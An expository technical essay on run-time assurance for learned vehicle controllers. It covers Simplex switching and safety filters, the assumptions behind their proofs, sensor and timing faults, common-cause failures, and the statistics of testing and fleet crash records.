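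*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, lists three ways to build the check. If the vehicle's response to a command is certain, the monitor can simulate a single step. If the response is uncertain, the monitor can compute every state the vehicle might reach in one step and reject the command if any of them lies outside the recoverable set. The crudest method skips the prediction and switches whenever the vehicle comes within a fixed margin of the set's boundary. The margin is as wide as the farthest the state could move in one step. This method also overrides good commands near the boundary, including a command to brake.

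A monitor that forecasts the baseline controller's whole manoeuvre has to predict further ahead, and the forecast must end in a safe state. If it ends with the car still moving, it doesn't show whether the car will be safe a second later. Hobbs and colleagues call the safe end states a backup set. For a road vehicle, this usually means being stopped in a safe place. For an aeroplane, which cannot stop, it might mean flying in a holding circle.

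### Switching and filtering

Simplex either accepts a command or discards it, while a safety filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. If the learned controller commands a safe left turn at a dangerous speed, a filter can keep the turn and reduce the speed, whereas Simplex hands both steering and speed to the baseline controller. Engineers commonly build filters from control barrier functions, which limit how fast the safety margin may shrink.

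A filter also brakes earlier and more gently than a switch. Abrupt switching makes the ride unpleasant, and Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators and interruptions to on-board components among its other drawbacks.

A filter may also restrict the learned controller less than Simplex does. Simplex confines the vehicle to states from which one baseline controller can recover, whereas a filter searches over all available commands and may let the car continue if a swerve would still avoid the obstacle.

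The filter needs an accurate model of how every available command moves the vehicle, while a switch to full braking depends mainly on how well the car brakes. When faults may have changed the steering as well as the brakes, this is a good reason to prefer the switch, even though it gives a rougher ride.

### When the learned controller gets control back

In the original Simplex design, the learned controller stayed off until a person switched it on again. A driverless car has no such person on board, so its software must determine when to return control to the learned controller. If it returns control as soon as the vehicle re-enters the recoverable set, the same bad command may immediately trigger another takeover, and control can switch back and forth several times a second. If it waits too long, the trip takes longer because the backup controller is designed only for safety.

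*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) measured how much switching to a safer controller slowed a robot that followed set paths. On a cosine-shaped path, the monitor never intervened, and the robot averaged 0.543 m/s, almost the same speed as with the learned controller alone. On a square path, the monitor switched to the safer controller and the average speed fell. A rule against switching back too soon kept the safer controller in control for at least 12.45 seconds each time.

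### Experiments with learned controllers

Phan and colleagues gave their monitor a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. They simulated a disc-shaped rover, 20 cm across, driving towards a target among 12 fixed obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. A neural network set its accelerations, and 32 sensors around its rim measured distances. The rover needs 0.2 m to stop from full speed. The monitor added 0.21 m for clearance and for gaps between the sensors, so it intervened if the next step would bring the rover closer than 0.41 m to an obstacle. It returned control to the network only when every sensor read at least 0.81 m, which ruled out another takeover for the next four steps.

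The monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points. Neural Simplex is new in that the network learns from these interventions. While the baseline controller drives, the network keeps outputting commands that the rover does not carry out, and a training program penalises those that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable set. The network was then tested without protection from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it output an unrecoverable command in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 updates, it output an unrecoverable command in 8 runs and reached the target in 970.

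Another result in the same paper matters more for degraded protection. The researchers trained networks to control an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless something keeps correcting it. For some networks, the training program replaced each unrecoverable command with a safe one from the baseline controller and trained the network on the replacement. It penalised other networks for the unrecoverable commands they had proposed. In tests without protection, the penalised networks never proposed an unrecoverable command, while the networks trained on replacements did so in all 1,000 runs, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps.

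The mechanism seen in the pendulum could easily carry over to cars. If a backup corrects a controller's mistakes during training without signaling this to the controller, the controller may never learn to avoid them. The two then perform well together, but their joint record is weak evidence of how the controller would drive if the backup failed.

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) applies Simplex to lane changes in dense traffic. Braking alone may not be enough during a lane change, because a car halfway into the next lane can have another coming up behind it. The system, Simplex-Drive, pairs a learned controller with a baseline controller that uses velocity obstacles, a robotics method for ruling out any speed and direction that would lead to a collision if the other vehicles kept to their present course.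 The paper proves the design correct and reports that in simulation it always kept the car safe without reducing its performance. But the baseline controller needs the position and velocity of every nearby vehicle, far more information than the rover needed to brake.

Musau and colleagues moved from simulation to hardware, using a one-tenth-scale racing car. Four learned controllers steered it in turn while the throttle held a constant speed. The monitor had 25 milliseconds to compute a series of boxes containing every position the car could reach in the next second if its command did not change. If a box touched a wall or a traffic cone, a controller that steers towards open gaps took over. The learned controller regained control only after its proposed commands had passed 25 safety checks in a row, which took 1.25 seconds.

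The car collided in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs (6.5%). Of these collisions, 53 happened at the highest speed, 1.5 m/s, with the two controllers that had learned by imitation. The real car had no collisions in 80 runs.

The hardware result, 80 runs without a collision, is weaker than it looks. The researchers ran the real car at no more than 1 m/s and without cones. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, so the monitor kept predicting contact with the walls, and the learned controllers drove only 9% to 26% of the time, depending on the setup. The runs therefore mostly tested the gap-following controller. Even for future runs under the same conditions, the result is compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 4%.

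### What the proof assumes

The proof behind run-time assurance needs five things to be true:

- The monitor knows the vehicle's state, at least to within a stated error.
- The vehicle responds to commands as its model predicts, within stated bounds.
- The baseline controller really can keep the vehicle safe from anywhere in the recoverable set.
- The switch happens on time.
- Whatever makes the learned controller fail leaves the monitor and the baseline controller working.

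Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, add an easily overlooked condition called "no bypass", which means that the learned controller must have no other route to the actuators. If its computer could also steer the car through a maintenance connection, for example, the proof would not cover those commands.

When an assumption fails, the theorem no longer applies. The vehicle may still be safe, depending on how large the error is and how much margin the engineers left.

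### A switch that comes too late

Suppose that the engineers of the car travelling at 20 m/s know that its distance sensor can be wrong by up to 5 m. They therefore set the switch at 48.3 m, which is 5 m more than the car needs. Then a fault makes the sensor read 10 m too long. When it reads 48.3 m, the obstacle is really 38.3 m away. The car covers 10 m before the brakes act, which leaves 28.3 m. Braking at 6 m/s² over that distance reduces the speed to

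√(20² − 2 × 6 × 28.3) ≈ 7.7 m/s,

or about 28 km/h, and the car hits the obstacle at that speed.

Someone reading the monitor's log would find nothing wrong with the takeover. The switch came at 48.3 m, as the engineers intended, and the sensor still read 10 m at impact.

Other faults use up the same margin:

| What goes wrong | Distance left when the brakes act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.3 m | Stops 5 m short |
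| Sensor reads 5 m too long | 33.3 m | Stops just at the obstacle |
| Sensor reads 10 m too long | 28.3 m | Hits at 7.7 m/s |
| Takeover comes 0.5 s late | 28.3 m | Hits at 7.7 m/s |
| Brakes deliver only 3 m/s² | 38.3 m | Hits at 13.0 m/s |
| Sensor reads 10 m too long and brakes deliver only 3 m/s² | 28.3 m | Hits at 15.2 m/s |
| Baseline controller never acts | none | Hits at 20 m/s |

The 5 m margin can absorb a 5 m sensor error, a quarter-second delay, or a 13% loss of braking force, but not two of these at full size. A safety argument that justifies the margin separately for each fault counts the same 5 m several times.

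A wider margin would help, but the car must detect the obstacle before the switching point. On a dark road where its sensors detect obstacles only up to 43.3 m away, the 5 m margin lowers the highest safe speed from 20 m/s to 18.7 m/s, and a 10 m margin lowers it to 17.2 m/s.

Some protection remains when the sensor is faulty. Even though the switch happens late, it cuts the car's kinetic energy by 85%, leaving it moving at 7.7 m/s. If the engineers can show that no fault makes the sensor read more than 10 m too long, they can still formally guarantee that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle at more than 7.7 m/s, though not that it will avoid the collision. Without a limit on the fault, they can't guarantee a maximum impact speed either.

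Old data can cause the same crash. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists stale information as one way monitors fail, along with wrong thresholds, gaps in coverage, interrupted service and too many alerts. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, a distance measured half a second ago is 10 m too long, even if the measurement was perfect. The paper recommends that developers specify the signal's update rate, the threshold and the response deadline for each monitored condition.

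An attacker can also make the sensors give false readings, which error limits based on ordinary sensor noise do not cover.

### When the vehicle differs from its model

If the brakes weaken, the monitor switches too late even when every measurement is right, because its model still uses the old braking force. If braking drops to 3 m/s² and the monitor still switches at 48.3 m, which includes the 5 m allowance for sensor error, the guarantee holds only for speeds up to 14.7 m/s.

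One remedy is to keep the model up to date. *SL1-Simplex* (2020) describes a version of Simplex that revises its model with the vehicle's latest sensor data and then recalculates the control. The researchers tested it on AutoRally, a research platform smaller than a real car, and left full-size trials for later.

Updating the model from driving data works less well for emergency braking, because an hour of gentle braking provides little evidence of how the car would brake at full force. The first emergency stop would provide that evidence, but only after the switch had happened. A brake test at the start of each trip would detect some of these faults, but not brakes that overheat later on a mountain descent.

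### When the baseline controller is unverified

For the F1/10 racing car, Musau and colleagues chose a gap-following baseline controller because it was simple and good at avoiding collisions, but they did not verify it. The remaining guarantee comes from their algorithm for computing the boxes, which does have a proof. As long as the model is accurate, the algorithm guarantees that the present command won't cause a collision within the next second.

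This guarantee does not establish that the gap-following controller could still prevent a crash afterwards, which Simplex requires. The car might pass the check and, a moment later, be where every path hits a wall. The researchers acknowledge this. In later runs, they eliminated the 53 high-speed collisions by having the monitor look more than one second ahead. This gives the controller more room to prevent a crash but doesn't prove that it will succeed.

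If a claim of "provable" safety rests on a proof about the monitor's prediction, that proof does not cover the baseline controller, which has to stop the car.

### When the switch misses its deadline

A monitor can produce a correct result too late. Musau and colleagues ran their monitor on ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when each task will finish. On the real car's computer, with 10 milliseconds allowed for each calculation, the monitor missed up to 1.7% of its deadlines. With 25 milliseconds, it missed at most 0.07%, or about one every 70 seconds at 20 checks a second.

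At 20 m/s, one missed check means the car travels 1 m further before it brakes, which the 5 m margin easily covers. Ten in a row add 10 m and lead to the crash at 7.7 m/s. An average miss rate does not show whether the misses come singly or in bursts. Bursts are likely when a crowded scene overloads the computer, which is also when the car is most likely to need the monitor.

It therefore makes sense to treat an alarm that comes too late as no alarm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does this for a monitor that watches for failures during operation, counting a failure as missed if the alarm doesn't sound while the fallback can still work. Developers choose the miss rate they will tolerate and use recorded trips to set the alarm accordingly. The calculation assumes that new trips are statistically similar to the recorded ones, but it also bounds how far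 the true miss rate can depart from the calculated one if they aren't. This limits how often the monitor misses failures overall, but doesn't guarantee that it will catch a failure on any particular trip.

### Monitors with random errors

Even a small error rate can grow quickly when the learned controller is allowed to try again. Suppose that a monitor approves an unsafe plan 5% of the time. Many planners generate several candidates, and when the monitor rejects one, they submit the next. If every candidate is unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of n candidates is

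1 − 0.95ⁿ.

Wan and colleagues calculate that this is 40% for 10 candidates and 92% for 50. Repeated attempts by the planner are enough to cause this, even without hostile intent. The result depends on how the errors are related. If the monitor makes the same mistake on all the candidates or on none, retries add no risk.

To fix this, the researchers have the monitor work out the whole set of acceptable commands before it considers any proposal. They prove that a low probability of this set containing an unsafe command is both necessary and sufficient to limit the risk of carrying one out, whatever the learned controller proposes. A safety filter built from a control barrier function already works with such a set, if it has the true state and a correct model.

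Errors also add up over time. If αₜ is the probability of a bad set at check t, and η is the remaining risk in the design of the baseline controller, the chance of a safety violation over a whole trip is at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + η.

At 20 checks a second, an hour of driving contains 72,000 checks. With an error rate of one in a million per check, the limit is 7.2% per hour before accounting for η. Lowering the limit to one in a million per hour would require an error rate of about 1.4 in 100 billion per check.

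The true risk is probably much lower, since the formula allows for a learned controller that proposes an unsafe command every time the monitor would miss it. A real controller proposes safe commands most of the time. But if the monitor makes random errors, developers who want to claim the lower figure must show how rarely the learned controller proposes unsafe commands. Run-time assurance was supposed to make that evidence unnecessary.

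Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no clever design can avoid. Consider two situations that call for different decisions, such as an empty road in low sun and the same road with a white lorry across it. Let δ measure how different the sensor data are in the two cases, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart. Let α be the probability of approving something unsafe, and β the probability of refusing to continue when the road is in fact clear. Then

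α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the glare is so bad that δ is only 0.1, a monitor that misses the lorry at most 1% of the time must stop the car on the empty road at least 89% of the time. Better software can't improve on this with the same sensor data. The car needs a sensor that the glare doesn't affect, or it must stay out of low sun.

### Can a monitor be simpler than what it checks?

The calculation for an emergency stop is simple and needs only the car's speed, its braking force and the distance to the obstacle. But the distance has to come from perception, which is much of what makes a learned controller hard to verify. If the monitor takes its distances from the learned controller's own list of objects and that list omits a lorry, the monitor will miss the lorry too, and the baseline controller won't act.

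The experiments with small vehicles avoid this problem by relying on information that a car on a public road does not have. Musau and colleagues told the monitor in advance where the cones were. Phan and colleagues assumed that both controllers could observe the full state, though they note that reconstructing it from partial observations is error-prone.

The monitor can still be simpler if its task is narrower. The learned controller must recognise cyclists, predict what they will do and plan around them, whereas a monitor for emergency braking could get by with detecting that something solid is ahead. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design of this kind, Perception Simplex. It detects obstacles by applying fixed geometric rules to lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. At distance x, it is guaranteed to detect any obstacle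 whose height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for the guarantee to apply. This in turn limits how fast the car may drive and still be sure of stopping.

A monitor this simple does not know which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake for a car parked safely at the side. Synergistic Simplex reduces these false stops by letting the monitor use the learned system's lane detection. It brakes for an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores obstacles further to the side. The researchers tested the idea in a driving simulator, where they made the learned controller overlook an obstacle, with ten runs for each setup:

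| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in a neighbouring lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | Collided in every run | Completed every run |
| Perception Simplex | Never collided | Completed 10% of runs |
| Synergistic Simplex | Never collided | Completed 70% of runs |

Neither protected system completed a route when the obstacle was in the car's lane, because each run ended once the car had braked to a stop. In a separate test, the monitor sent the obstacle's position to the planner so that the planner could search for a way around it, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs. Finishing depended on the planner starting the lane change before the car came close enough for the monitor to brake.

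Using learned outputs in a monitor normally undermines its purpose, and Bansal and colleagues say that certification standards prohibit it. They argue that it is acceptable when the learned output and the function being monitored are independent, meaning that neither feeds into the other. By their account, lane detection qualifies because obstacle detection does not depend on it. An image-processing stage that feeds obstacle detection does not qualify, since a single fault there could hide an obstacle from both the learned controller and the monitor.

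Their theorem preserves the original guarantee, which covers a failure of obstacle detection alone. It assumes that obstacles stand still, although the guarantee also holds for those moving away from the car, and that the sensors and brakes work. If lane detection fails as well, neither system guarantees safety, but Synergistic Simplex carries more risk. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to a dangerous action directly, f₂ the same for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the monitor. When both functions have failed, the probability of a dangerous action is f₁ under Perception Simplex and

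f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

under Synergistic Simplex. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the probability rises from 20% to 56%. With no monitor it would be 92%.

The researchers consider this trade acceptable because a car with faulty lane detection is in danger anyway. Whether it is acceptable depends on how often the two functions fail together, which their definition of independence does not determine. In their test system, one end-to-end model produces both the lane boundaries and the list of obstacles from the same camera and lidar. Even if neither output feeds into the other, low sun can corrupt both at once. The learned controller would then overlook a stopped lorry. The monitor would detect the lorry but, because the lane boundaries had shifted sideways, place it in the next lane and only release the throttle.

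## How much safety does a backup add?

The benefit of a backup depends on how often the vehicle needs it and how often it then works. Safety engineers call each occasion of need a demand. Here, a demand is a hazardous failure of the learned controller, meaning one that would cause harm if nothing intervened. If these failures occur at a rate of λ per hour and the backup misses a fraction q of them, then

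harm rate = λ × q.

Suppose, for illustration, that the controller fails hazardously once in 100,000 hours and the backup misses one demand in 1,000. Harm then occurs once in 100 million hours, so the backup appears to make the vehicle a thousand times safer.

The formula holds only if q reflects the demands this controller creates in practice and the backup's actual condition. A value of q measured on a test track with clean, new sensors may be far too low.

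### Unprotected hours and shared failures

Suppose the backup is switched off or broken for 1% of driving hours. Every hazardous failure in those hours causes harm, which adds 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour to the average rate of harm, ten times as much as all the protected hours contribute.

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables both the controller and its backup, such as low sun on a camera they share. If 5% of the controller's hazardous failures have a common cause, they add 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

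| Source of harm | Calculation | Harm per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A working backup misses the demand | 10⁻⁵ × 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ |
| The backup is absent for 1% of hours | 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 5% of failures also disable the backup | 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | | about 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

With these numbers, the backup makes the vehicle about 16 times safer rather than 1,000 times. Improving the backup to miss only one demand in 10,000 would reduce the total by less than 2%, while halving the share of common-cause failures would reduce it by about 40%.

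The average also doesn't show how dangerous the unprotected hours are. The harm rate during such an hour is 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the rate with a working backup and no shared failures, so it matters a great deal how long the vehicle keeps operating without protection.

The 10⁻⁷ in the table assumes that the controller fails no more often in unprotected hours than in others. That assumption is optimistic if darkness or heavy rain weakens both the controller and the backup. If the controller fails ten times as often in unprotected hours, they add 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is more than everything else in the table.

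### Faults that build up between checks

A latent fault leaves the vehicle unprotected until a check finds it. Suppose the backup develops such faults at a constant rate r, and a check every T hours finds and repairs all of them. A fault is about equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts for half the interval. The backup is therefore broken for a fraction of about

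rT/2

of the time, provided that rT is small.

With one fault per 10,000 hours and a check every 200 hours, the backup is broken an average of 1% of the time, as shown in the table. Checking it before every two-hour trip would reduce this to 0.01% and cut the resulting harm from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per hour. If nobody ever checked the backup, it would be broken for an average of 21% of a 5,000-hour working life.

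Real checks miss some faults. A self-test might confirm that a radar has power and returns a signal, but not that it points straight ahead. If the 200-hour check finds only 90% of faults, the other 10% build up for the life of the vehicle. They leave the backup broken about 2.5% of the time, on top of 0.9% from the faults the check does find. More frequent checks reduce only the 0.9%, so beyond a certain point, making the check more thorough helps more than repeating it more often.

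### The Joo Koon collision

A train collision at Joo Koon station in Singapore in November 2017, which did not involve learned control, shows how a vehicle can lose protection without anyone noticing. The line's new signalling system was meant to keep trains apart by maintaining a protective "bubble" around each one.

According to Malay Mail (2017), a train left its depot with a software protection feature and lost it when it passed a faulty signalling circuit. Torque reports that one protective bubble had already failed and that the train was running on a second, which the control centre did not expect anything to disable. The train stopped at Joo Koon to let its passengers off because of a signalling anomaly. The signalling system now registered it as having three cars instead of six, and the train behind, in automatic mode, miscalculated the gap and hit it.

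The collision, in Singapore, injured 37 people. *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018) attributes it to the new system's software logic, which could not handle an unforeseen combination of failures. That combination arose because the line was running old and new signalling systems side by side.

More frequent checks at the depot would not have helped, since the train still had its protection when it left. The formula rT/2 also assumes that faults occur at random at a known rate. Khaw (2018), in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, explained that the failures had to occur in a specific sequence, which the supplier, Thales, had not anticipated or seen before. Nobody could therefore have estimated how often that sequence would occur.

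The wrong train length both let the second train move forward and removed the protection that should have stopped it. This belongs with the common-cause failures in the table above, although an engineer listing the parts separately might well have counted automatic driving and train separation as two layers.

The second train had a driver with an emergency stop button as a backup, but the train's logs showed that he could not brake in time. Khaw told parliament that neither the drivers nor the control centre knew that the bubble could be lost. If they had known, the driver could have switched to manual driving or kept the train from moving, but as it was, he had no reason to act until it was too late.

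### Why two failure probabilities rarely multiply

Safety arguments often multiply the failure probabilities of two systems. If a controller and its backup each fail on one demand in 1,000, this method predicts that both will fail on one demand in a million. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why this calculation is usually wrong, even when separate teams build the two systems.

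The reason is that some demands are harder than others. If one system fails, the demand was probably a hard one, which makes it more likely that the other system fails too. The probability that both fail is

p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two average failure probabilities. θ₁ and θ₂ are the probabilities that each system fails on a given demand, and the covariance measures how far these rise and fall together from one demand to the next.

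Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, perhaps because the obstacle is a dark lorry at dusk. Each system fails on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the easy ones, so each fails on one demand in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors on any given hard demand are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, of all demands. This is a hundred times the rate of one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

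Two systems give better protection when they tend to fail on different demands. Darkness impairs a camera but not a radar, so pairing them should lower the covariance. Littlewood and Rushby think that people have become too pessimistic about using two different designs. Airbus has used diverse flight control software for years, apparently without a critical failure in those systems, and experiments show considerable benefits on average. But a safety argument for a particular car needs the covariance for that car, which an average across many projects doesn't provide.

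### A backup that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplication is legitimate. It came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that could each shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it was fault-free, so it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and simple enough that it might have no design faults at all.

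For such a system, the researchers replace the question "how often does it fail?" with "how likely is it that it can ever fail?" They call a system perfect if it never fails critically, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple system is not perfect. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect.
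2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does.
3. Imperfection is a fixed property of a design and does not vary from one demand to the next. Once p_A is known, learning that the simple system is imperfect gives no information about whether the complex one will fail on this particular demand.
4. The probability that both fail is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

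The third step is unavailable for two ordinary, fallible systems, because hard demands link their failures.

In practice nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If the complex system fails in testing, the assessor may start to wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for everything that the two systems share. The bound becomes roughly

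C + P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's own estimates. With C at 10⁻⁵, P_A at 10⁻³ and P_B at 10⁻², it is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If further work brought both estimates down to 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. The researchers chose this value of C partly because British nuclear guidance recommends going no lower for common-cause faults.

They also describe a method that uses confidence levels and doesn't require the assessor's beliefs to be independent. The rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, which leaves a 15% chance that it is not.

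In a car, the learned controller creates the demands on the backup, so the corresponding bound on the harm rate is λ × (C + P_B), where C is now the share of the controller's failures that also disable the backup. If engineers are 99% sure that the backup design is perfect, P_B is 0.01. With λ at 10⁻⁵ per hour and C set to zero, the bound is 10⁻⁷ per hour. This bound reflects a 99% chance that the design never lets a controller failure through and a 1% chance that it may let all of them through, in every car of that type.

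Few car backups could plausibly be called perfect as a whole. An obstacle detector that sometimes misses a pedestrian at night is imperfect, and a single failure in the final tests rules out the claim. Perfection is more plausible for the logic that orders full braking once it has received a distance. Even a perfectly designed backup can fail if its hardware breaks, and Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of their calculation for simplicity. Assessing a car with a misaligned radar would therefore also require the latent-fault calculation.

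Their example of a common-cause failure is an Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel on its way from Hong Kong to London in 2005. Two of its engines stopped although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever appeared healthier. Both had known faults, and the one it chose could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and was working, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, so the crew did not get the warning when they needed it. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that this rule was meant to prevent false alarms.

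They also count the harm that a backup does by acting unnecessarily. Missed interventions matter only when there is a demand, but false ones can happen at any time, so a low demand rate does not reduce the risk from false ones. If a car's backup brakes for no reason once in 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 injures someone, it adds 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, ten times the harm from missed demands in the first example.

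### How many hours of testing?

Another approach is to avoid multiplication and test the whole vehicle. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain what the usual "95% confidence" means here. If the true failure rate were higher than claimed, the chance of completing the test without a failure would be at most 5%. At a constant rate λ, the chance of driving T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives

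T ≈ 3/λ.

A claim of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour therefore needs about 3 × 10⁵ failure-free hours. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, could accumulate these in one year. A claim of 10⁻⁸ needs about 3 × 10⁸ hours, which would take the same fleet a thousand years. A single failure during the test raises the requirement by more than half, to about 4.7/λ hours.

Testing the backup separately saves time only if engineers stage the demands, on a track or in simulation. Showing that the backup misses no more than one demand in 1,000 takes about 3,000 successful interventions. If the controller creates one demand in 100,000 hours, 3,000 natural demands take 3 × 10⁸ hours to arrive, exactly as long as before.

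Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing of this sort feasible for failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, provided the tests occur in the same proportions as in real operation and the testers can reliably tell success from failure. The first condition is very hard to meet for a learned controller, because engineers would have to know which failures it will produce, and in what proportions, before it has produced more than a handful. Staged tests are also likely to leave out the shared causes that dominate the table, since a tester who makes the controller overlook an obstacle will usually leave the backup's sensors working normally.

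A test result also applies only to what the engineers tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the testing behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software, so a developer who updates the controller every month can't simply add up the testing from different months.

Zhao and colleagues partly defend doing so. They argue that a backup safety subsystem that does not use machine learning may reduce the vehicle's overall failure rate so much that changes in the learned controller barely affect it. They call this only a first approximation, because each new version of the controller changes which failures the backup has to catch. The defence also depends entirely on having the backup, because without it every change in the controller's failure rate changes the harm rate.

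### Conservative Bayesian inference

Road tests are rarely the only evidence. Engineers may also have verified the emergency braking logic or completed long simulations, and Bayesian inference lets them use this evidence. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what the assessor believes before the test, and updates it with the results. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence for that much detail. When the test contains no failures, details the assessor had to invent can largely determine the conclusion.

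Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering target ε, and the lowest physically plausible rate. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim.

Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most p, which is higher than ε, and the test consists of n hours without a failure. In the least favourable prior, the failure rate is either exactly ε, with probability θ, or just above p, with probability 1 − θ. The assessor's confidence in the claim after the test is then at least

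θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For a claim of 10⁻⁸ per hour and an engineering target of 10⁻⁹, the formula gives these test lengths:

| Confidence before the test that the target is met | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 × 10⁸ |
| 90% | 8.3 × 10⁷ |
| 94% | 2.1 × 10⁷ |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs about a quarter of the hours the classical method requires, though confidence means something different in each method. The fleet of 100 cars would still need about 280 years.

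Zhao and colleagues point to the simple safety subsystem as a likely source of the prior confidence, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. This makes the method much less useful when protection is degraded. If the 90% confidence comes from verifying an emergency brake, it no longer applies once the brake is faulty. The assessor then has to start from the confidence that the learned controller alone can support, and needs more test hours.

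*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the method to a monitor. The assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor meets a very strict accuracy target and reaches 95% after a long run without errors. The monitor then makes one error, and the amount of further error-free operation needed to restore 95% confidence depends on what the log records about that error.

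Restoring confidence in a monitor after an error looks manageable if the log records only that an error occurred. But the same cautious method can require a thousand times as much evidence if the log also records whether the monitor missed a danger or raised a false alarm. In one case, a monitor that fails after 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions needs about 10¹³ more, which would take about 140 million hours at 20 decisions a second. Restoring confidence can even be impossible. An assessor who can't rule out that a good monitor would raise occasional false alarms but practically never miss a danger has to treat a single miss as overwhelming evidence that this monitor is not a good one.

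Leaving detail out of a log can make a monitor look better than the full record would, even to an assessor trying to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad avoid this by having an assessor with an incomplete log calculate the result for every possible mix of errors and use the worst result.

They also examine the assumption that each decision is an independent trial. Even an unreliable monitor can get through a long easy stretch, such as weeks of clear weather on familiar streets, without an error. If the assessor allows for this, confidence rises at first as error-free decisions accumulate but then falls, because a very long clean record starts to look more like evidence of easy conditions than of a good monitor.

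### What fleet mileage can show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has the largest record of driving without a person at the wheel, with 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, 95% fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers on comparable roads. That works out to about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the underlying rate is uncertain, but even its upper 95% limit is about 0.03 per million miles, one seventh of the human figure.

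Waymo compiled these results itself, but it used federally required crash reports and peer-reviewed methods. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied a smaller sample of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, as Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports. The institute found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but more in Austin.

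This is good evidence that the service as a whole has injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same streets. Waymo acknowledges, however, that it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. A fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that such crashes occur less than once in 100 million miles. The comparison also excludes freeways, includes little or no driving in snow, and combines results from many software versions.

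Waymo's crash record is much weaker evidence about driving without backup, because its vehicles have remote assistance, which the company describes as part of the design from the beginning. Crash counts measure only the product of the controller's failure rate, λ, and the probability that the backup misses a demand, q. A harm rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour could come from a controller that fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and a backup that misses one demand in 100, or from a controller that fails at 10⁻³ per hour and a backup that misses one in 10,000. Losing the backup would raise the harm rate 100-fold in the first case and 10,000-fold in the second.

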